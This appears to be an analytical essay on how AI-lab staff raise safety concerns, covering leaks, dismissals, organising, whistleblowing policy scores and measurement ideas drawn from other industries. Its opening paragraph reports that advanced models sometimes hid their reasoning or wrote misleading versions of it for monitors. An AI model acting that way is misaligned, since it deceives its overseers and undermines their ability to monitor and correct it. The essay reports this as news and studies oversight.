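On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen unnamed sources described the debate, saying that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

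OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow down releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when that was costly, and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. It added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

That last point is a good one, because some people propose keeping the most powerful models inside the companies. This would stop customers from misusing them directly, but the public would depend even more on what staff were willing to say.

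Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but the number doesn't show what share of the workforce holds these views. Some sources were outside the two companies, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues. Readers also can't tell whether a source ran the tests or heard about them from someone else. The claim that executives are out of touch is hard to reconcile with Marks' remark about senior staff, though he may have been thinking of senior researchers. The report is fairly good evidence that a serious argument was going on inside both companies, but it doesn't reliably show which side was winning.

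### Requests that an employer can refuse

Executives could sign the July letter because it asked something of the government, so nobody at OpenAI had to delay a launch. An executive can also agree to slow down if every rival does, knowing that the rivals may never all agree. A better test of whether a company accepts criticism is how it responds to a request that it could grant alone, to its own disadvantage.

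In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse any Pentagon contract for classified work. In May staff at Meta petitioned against a programme that records employees' computer use to train AI models. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that over 1,600 people signed. That is more than signed the July letter across the whole industry. People may object more readily to something that happens at their own desk every day than to a risk that may never materialise. Meta didn't answer Bansal's request for comment.

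In the best-known earlier campaign, Google staff objected in 2018 to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Andrias recounts in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that they circulated an open letter, asked pointed questions at company meetings and formed an online group to discuss how to protest. About 4,000 people, roughly one in twenty of Google's staff, signed the letter, and around a dozen resigned. In response, Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract and published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

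The Maven campaigners had several advantages over the people calling for a slowdown. They wanted Google to drop one contract, which was small for a company of its size. Its executives could do that without asking a competitor or a government, and everyone could see whether they had done it.

But the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, so the campaign changed Google's actions more than the military's. Google dropped its promise on weapons in February 2025, which shows that a letter can win a decision but someone has to notice if the company later reverses it. A year later, Google's staff were writing letters about the Pentagon again. A month after the April letter, Google DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise, partly because of military contracts.

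### The case for going public

Supporters of going public argue that it makes internal channels work, because a manager can ignore a concern with little consequence if she knows it will never become public. OpenAI had threatened departing employees' equity for years, but dropped the threat within a week of the first press report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative says that one employee's resignation and public disclosure contributed to Google abandoning a censored search engine for China. It also says that Timnit Gebru's departure led to a letter with 7,000 signatures, an inquiry from Congress and changes to how Google organised its work on AI ethics. These are famous cases, so they don't show how often going public fails.

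The threat of public criticism can push managers to fix problems, but only if staff keep quiet about problems that managers have dealt with properly. Suppose fixing a problem costs $1 million and a public row would cost $20 million. A manager who cares only about money will fix it if ignoring it raises the chance of a row by more than five percentage points. But if staff would go to the press whatever she did, fixing the problem wouldn't reduce that chance, and she would have no financial reason to do so.

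It makes sense to complain internally first, as the Right to Warn signatories proposed, but this is dangerous for anyone who later leaks. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a blog post from November, calls complaining internally and then leaking a classic mistake, because the company can easily guess that the same person did both. Some companies also check how often each employee opened a document that later leaked. A group can partly avoid this problem. If 50 people have complained to the head of safety, a later news story doesn't point to any one of them, though all 50 may come under suspicion.

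The law helps little here, because most whistleblower protections don't cover talking to a reporter.

### What leaks cost

Managers who fear leaks can respond by telling staff less, as Google did in 2019. Its staff had been able to question the founders and executives at weekly all-hands meetings, and had raised Project Maven there. That November Pichai made the meetings monthly and limited them mostly to products and strategy. He blamed both falling attendance and a coordinated effort to share what people said there. The change took away most of the chances staff had to question executives in front of their colleagues.

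AI companies also have trade secrets and security methods to protect. When Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access to its systems in October, it told its own staff to share information with them, except for some categories, including model designs, because the risk of leaks was high. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports this example and gives the fullest account of the three dismissals at OpenAI that autumn.

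On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security team asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. A week later the company dismissed all three. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help with it. The three dismissed researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the story.

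They then wrote to OpenAI's safety committees that they had worked within the norms of the time and that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied in a statement printed in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). It repeated that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, and said it had also found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. According to Astral Codex Ten, the accusations seem false, but outsiders still can't tell whether they are because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence.

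The fear is also hard to measure. The three have an interest in saying it exists, and OpenAI has an interest in denying it. The blogger thezvi noticed that current OpenAI staff hadn't commented publicly, which could mean that they were afraid, trusted the investigation or didn't know what had happened. Before his dismissal, Korbak had posted that he was very happy to be allowed to say he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. A colleague who read that post and then heard about the dismissal may give little weight to what the investigators found.

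The leak hurt people trying to make AI safer. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the article undermined their work on an agreement between companies not to build models whose reasoning nobody can monitor. Balesni had spent weeks on a proposal for such an agreement and had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI allowed him to share it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets first.

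These cases don't prove that leaks generally make companies more secretive. Google's meetings are the clearest example of leaks having that effect. OpenAI's known restriction is on contact with outsiders, and METR says OpenAI redacted some of the findings from a later pilot project. Anthropic had already narrowed access to its full Risk Reports in July, but it didn't cite a leak as the reason.

Korbak wants companies to spell out how staff may work with outside auditors. A company could list the organisations staff may talk to, the subjects they may not discuss and the messaging apps they may use, and name someone who will answer borderline questions within a day. Anthropic's list of excluded categories does part of this. Clearer rules would let honest researchers know what is allowed, and let the company discipline a careless one without frightening everyone else.

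### Organising for longer than one letter

Staff who sign a letter have no easy way to check six months later whether the company kept its promises. Astral Codex Ten therefore argues for a lasting organisation of staff, which could be much less formal than a union. American labour law generally protects two or more employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union. The author thinks some safety questions count as working conditions, such as the staffing of safety teams. Employees who strike over other safety questions could lose their jobs, but he expects companies to be reluctant to dismiss dozens of researchers they can't replace.

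His most interesting idea is that staff at rival companies could coordinate their refusals. If OpenAI's managers said they had to build a less monitorable model before Anthropic did, staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would also refuse to build one. If both groups refused, neither company could use the other as an excuse. He admits that this might be on the edge of what the law allows, and that Meta or a Chinese company could still build such a model.

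He is an enthusiast and doesn't discuss some of the difficulties. American labour law excludes supervisors, so many of the most influential senior staff would have no protection. A staff body that campaigned on everything from computer monitoring to human extinction might also struggle to keep its members united. In November, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff was still helping interested employees and looking into possible models, so nobody yet knows what such a body could win.

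Companies could try a milder version themselves. Staff would elect two colleagues to meet the board's safety committee every quarter, without executives present, and go through the company's public promises one by one. They could tell other staff which promises the company had kept, but not how its models work. Altman's promise of access for outside evaluators would be a good place to start.

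## Measuring whether staff can speak up

Elected staff who check a company's promises would also want to know whether their colleagues report the problems they see. They could ask how many reports the company received last year, but that number may rise because there are more problems or because staff are more willing to report them.

### What a count of reports leaves out

Suppose Company A has 100 safety problems in a year and its staff report 20% of them. Company B has 40 problems and its staff report 60%.

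| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 100 | 40 |
| Share that staff report | 20% | 60% |
| Reports | 20 | 24 |
| Problems nobody reports | 80 | 16 |

B has less than half as many problems as A, and a fifth as many that managers don't know about, but a director who sees only the number of reports will think B is slightly worse. Edmondson faced the same puzzle in her hospital study, where the better-led units had more recorded drug errors.

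According to NAVEX Global (2018), which sells reporting hotlines, compliance officers said that many leadership teams aimed to receive no reports at all. NAVEX has a commercial reason to defend high numbers, but it is right that receiving no reports proves little, because a company can easily achieve this by not telling staff about the hotline or by making them uncomfortable about using it.

To tell A from B, a company needs to estimate what share of problems staff report. It could ask an auditor to look for problems without first seeing the reports. If the auditor finds 25 problems at A and staff had already reported five of them, the share is about 20%, so A's 20 reports imply about 100 problems. If she finds ten at B and staff had already reported six, the share is 60%, so B's 24 reports imply 40.

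This method gives only a rough estimate. Obvious problems are easier for both the auditor and the staff to spot, so the estimated share reported is too high and the estimated total is too low. Small samples also make the estimate uncertain. With five matches out of 25, the true share at A could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 41%, so the total could be anywhere from 50 to nearly 300. The directors can still learn more from a rough estimate than from the count.

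### Hotline records from American companies

The best evidence on what a high number of internal reports usually means comes from ordinary companies. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 companies listed in the United States. NAVEX supplied the records but withheld names and anything reporters had written in their own words. Stubben and Welch wanted to know whether companies with more reports later had more legal trouble or less. They would have more if reports mainly reflected the number of problems, but might have less if reports helped managers fix problems early.

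Companies with more internal reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were smaller. Stubben and Welch gave figures from an earlier version of the study in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They compared companies one standard deviation apart in how actively they used their reporting systems, roughly the gap between an average company and one more active than five-sixths of the others. The more active company had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. They found no sign that companies with more active internal systems had more reports made to regulators, which should reassure managers who fear that a hotline encourages staff to complain.

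These results make it hard to defend a target of zero, but they don't prove that reports prevent lawsuits. Stubben and Welch allowed for other differences between the companies, but they couldn't measure everything that makes a company well run. Good managers may encourage staff to report and also treat customers honestly, in which case the lawsuits might have been just as rare without the hotline. In the 2018 version, companies with weaker governance used their systems less, which fits that explanation. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to do something like randomly choose which companies promote their hotlines.

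The study is also only loosely related to AI safety. Human resources issues, such as harassment and discrimination, made up 54.9% of the reports, and workplace safety only 8.1%. A company can learn a lot about how it treats people from 300 harassment reports, but it can't learn from them whether an evaluator would challenge a launch.

*Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) warns that these systems can give a false impression of compliance in a company where misconduct is common. The paper is based on a laboratory experiment because the systems are so difficult to test inside real companies.

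### Scores for written policies

Outsiders can't see most AI companies' whistleblowing reports, so they have mainly rated documents. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute scored nine companies' whistleblowing policies using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. It rated each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, such as whether people who report concerns can appeal. It then sorted the items into five groups and averaged the group scores to get an overall score.

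| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| **Overall, July 2026** | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| **Overall, late 2025** | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

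Alibaba and the French company Mistral scored 0.5 in July, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. A company also gets zero on an item if the institute finds no information about it, so a low score may mean that the company has a bad policy, no policy or a private one.

The gap between the top four and the rest is probably real, but the order of the top three means little. Only four items cover AI safety, so each counts twice as much as each of the eight items on channels. If every item counted equally, Google would narrowly overtake Anthropic.

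Some of the score changes since late 2025 reflect real improvements. Anthropic had no public policy then and has one now, so its score for making the policy accessible rose from 0 to 10. Google's score, however, rose by 0.7 even though it told the institute that nothing had changed since the previous year, so the graders may have read similar evidence more generously.

OpenAI's scores show how a grader can miss what matters to an employee. Its scores rose from 0 to 10 on both acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, because its January policy set deadlines. But those deadlines don't apply to AI safety concerns. Its score for anonymous two-way reporting also fell from 10 to 0, which looks like a grading mistake because its policy says investigators can send questions to an anonymous reporter.

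None of the nine companies earned a point for measuring whether its system works, watching for retaliation during the year after an investigation, or getting an outsider to certify the system. Meta earned the only points in the group on checking the system, for training its staff.

### Meta's policy and Meta's record

Meta's score more than doubled in about half a year. Over half of the rise came from the AI safety group, where Meta's score went from 0 to 8. Yet Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was still developing its procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework. Under the planned procedure, staff could report anonymously, and all reports would go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. It is unclear whether the Chief AI Officer would also receive complaints about himself.

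Meta enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who had written a critical memoir, *Careless People*. An emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily and must abide by it. Her lawyer says he can't promote the book either.

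Meta may be within its legal rights, and a memoir about executives isn't a warning about an AI model. But a researcher at Meta who is deciding whether to report a danger has probably heard of Wynn-Williams and may never have opened the whistleblowing policy. The institute said Meta's policy scores were reasonable but undermined by the company's suppression of dissent, and advised Meta to bring its culture into line with its policy.

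The institute keeps a record for each company, covering known whistleblowing cases, contracts, leaks and departures over safety. It suggests that best practice is to have no credible retaliation case within two years, and at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. It gives double weight to the last two years so that companies benefit from reforming.

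A list of known cases has the same weakness as a count of reports. The institute found no public record of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, but staff there may be content, afraid to speak, or ignored by journalists. Google's record is long partly because the company is large, closely watched and subject to British employment tribunals, where claims become public. Accusations can also fail, as when a judge dismissed all three claims by a Google sales employee who said the company had made her redundant for reporting a manager. The July index covers evidence only up to 3 June, so it may miss later cases.

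### The same companies, rated differently

xAI scores 1 out of 10 from the Future of Life Institute but 75% for "speak-up culture" from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. The explanation is that they rated different documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked only at the published safety frameworks of 12 companies, and xAI's promises protection for staff who report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies.

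Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, got the highest mark, 90%. Anthropic's framework included anonymous reporting, a ban on retaliation and a promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Microsoft got 75%. OpenAI got 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate. OpenAI's separate whistleblower policy does make that promise, so including it in the framework could have raised the company's mark.

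Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. They also suggest that companies outside the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious commitments because they face less pressure to carry them out. "Promises about speaking up" would be a more accurate name for the category, since a framework can't show what a company's culture is like.

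AIWI avoids judging quality and rates only how much a company discloses. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the text of its campaign for companies to publish their policies, sets out three levels:

- **Level 0:** the company says that it has a policy and gives a contact address or a general promise not to retaliate.
- **Level 1:** it publishes the policy, including who can report what, who investigates, the deadlines and the right to appeal.
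- **Level 2:** it publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as retaliation complaints, reporters' satisfaction and whether staff trust it.

No AI company has reached Level 2. Anthropic promised in December 2025 to monitor compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews, which AIWI called a first among frontier AI companies. Anthropic had also given METR some information about how staff used its system, and it would reach Level 2 if it regularly published that kind of information. The levels measure only openness, so a company can reach Level 2 with terrible results.

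It is reasonable to ask companies to publish results. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 companies in the Netherlands, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. It also cites an assessment of more than 70 companies there that placed Google among the bottom three. Yet Google is near the top of the Future of Life Institute's table, so AI companies may look good mainly when compared with each other.

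### Millstone, the NHS and Boeing

Regulators and governments in other industries have gone beyond written policies, and they mostly did it by asking staff.

Under a 1996 order from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, consultants oversaw the Millstone nuclear plant. They interviewed workers, followed how managers dealt with individual concerns, and reported to both the Commission and the owner. The owner had to show that workers were willing to raise concerns, that their managers resolved them, that the employee concerns programme worked, and that executives could recognise and deal with retaliation.

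An outside team can also see how managers act under pressure. In August 1997, when the consultants were already at Millstone, the plant dismissed two contractors who had raised concerns about work on its valves. An annual count might have recorded the dismissals only as two departures. The owner then set up a board of executives to review serious disciplinary action before it took effect. The Commission lifted the order in 1999, after more than two years, so it can take years to persuade outsiders that a workplace has changed.

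After a 2015 review found that hospital staff in England were afraid to report poor care, National Health Service (NHS) organisations appointed "Freedom to Speak Up" guardians, whom staff can approach outside their line of management. According to NHS figures, guardians handled about 7,000 cases in 2017–18 and about 32,000 in 2023–24.

The NHS also asks its staff each year whether they feel safe to speak up about any concern. The share who said they did stayed at about 62% from 2021 to 2023, and only about half were confident that their organisation would address their concern. Over roughly the same period, the number of guardian cases rose by more than half. The guardians may have become better known without making staff in general feel safer, or they may have kept things from getting worse during a difficult period. The survey can't show which explanation is right, but its flat results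 mean that the rise in cases isn't proof of success or failure.

Guardians also ask people who have brought concerns to them whether they would speak up again, and about four in five of those who reply say yes. That is encouraging, but people who had a bad experience may be less likely to reply.

In July 2025, after a review of the many bodies overseeing patient safety, the government said it would abolish the National Guardian's Office, which trained the guardians and published the national figures. Guardians in individual NHS organisations were to stay. The reform may save money, but national figures are useful only if somebody keeps collecting them in the same way.

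After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel, which reported in February 2024, read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and held over 250 interviews. Boeing had several ways to raise concerns, including a reporting system called Speak Up, but the panel found that employees weren't sure which to use or when. It also doubted that the systems guaranteed open communication without retaliation, partly because managers could end up investigating reports from their own chain of command. Someone who read only the documents might have counted the range of channels as a strength.

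A month before the panel reported, a plug covering an unused door blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Boeing later said staff submitted about six times as many Speak Up reports in the first two months of 2024 as in the same months of 2023. Defects in its factories can't have increased sixfold in a year, so staff had presumably started reporting problems they had previously put up with, or thought management would finally listen.

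### Figures an AI company could publish

An AI company could combine these approaches in a one- or two-page annual report. All the figures can be gamed, so an outsider chosen by the board should collect or check them.

| Figure | How to game it | How to make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | Send a fast reply that answers nothing | Have an outsider read a sample of replies, and publish how many came after the launch in question |
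| Share of reports upheld | Discourage uncertain reports, or call weak findings "partly upheld" | Have outside experts re-examine some of the rejected reports |
| What changed | Count trivial changes | List delayed launches, extra tests and new safeguards separately |
| Reporters' later careers | Pay people to leave "voluntarily", or wait until the tracking ends | Count every departure, for at least two years |
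| Anonymous survey | Ask a soft question just after bonuses, and leave out who didn't reply | Ask the same questions in the same month each year, and publish the response rate |
| Share of audited problems that staff had already reported | Send the auditor to the best teams | Let her choose projects at random |

The share of concerns upheld is the easiest of these measures to misread. If staff report ten concerns and the company upholds nine, the share is 90% and the company has found nine problems. If they report 60, including many half-formed worries, and it upholds 18, the share is only 30%, but the company has found twice as many problems. A company should publish this figure without setting a target for it, because the easiest way for managers to raise it would be to tell evaluators to come back when they are certain.

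The best way for a company to detect subtle retaliation, which the other figures mostly miss, is to compare reporters' pay, promotions and departures with those of similar colleagues who reported nothing. But a single year's numbers will rarely prove much. If 15% of staff normally leave each year, three or four of 24 reporters would be expected to leave without any retaliation, and there is about a one in seven chance that six or more would. Several years of figures, or figures pooled from several companies, would be more reliable. Pooling would also protect privacy, since colleagues could identify a reporter in a table of only three people. The company can't track the careers of people who reported anonymously, who may have the most to fear.

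A survey reaches the people who never report anything, which makes it the hardest figure to do without. It should ask what they did as well as how they feel:

1. In the past year, did you see a safety problem that you didn't report?
2. Did you need time, staff or computing power for safety work that you didn't ask for?
3. Did you think a decision was unsafe and keep quiet about it?
4. If you did speak up, did you get a proper answer, and would you do it again?

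The second and third questions matter because the ratings of AI companies are almost entirely about whistleblowing. A company could get full marks on all of them even if its safety teams were too embarrassed to ask for more testing time.

A survey's response rate matters as much as its answers. If a company reports that 80% of respondents feel safe raising concerns, but only half of staff responded, then only 40% of staff have said they feel safe, well short of the Future of Life Institute's 70%. Those who didn't respond may be the ones who are afraid. Staff may also doubt that a survey on the company's own system is anonymous. One former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn who had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing. In such a company, low attendance could mean that staff were afraid to be seen learning the procedure.

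Managers shouldn't get bonuses for any of these figures. The first honest set will probably look bad, and as a company improves, the number of reports may rise and the share upheld may fall in the same year. Directors should say in advance that they expect this, or the managers who did most to encourage staff to speak up will have to defend the results.

In a nonprofit with twelve staff, percentages mean little, and people could be identified from their answers to an anonymous survey. An outsider whom the staff trust could instead talk to each of them for half an hour a year, ask everyone the same four questions, and tell the founder and the board only what several people had said. If only one person raises a serious concern, the outsider should ask that person's permission before passing it on.
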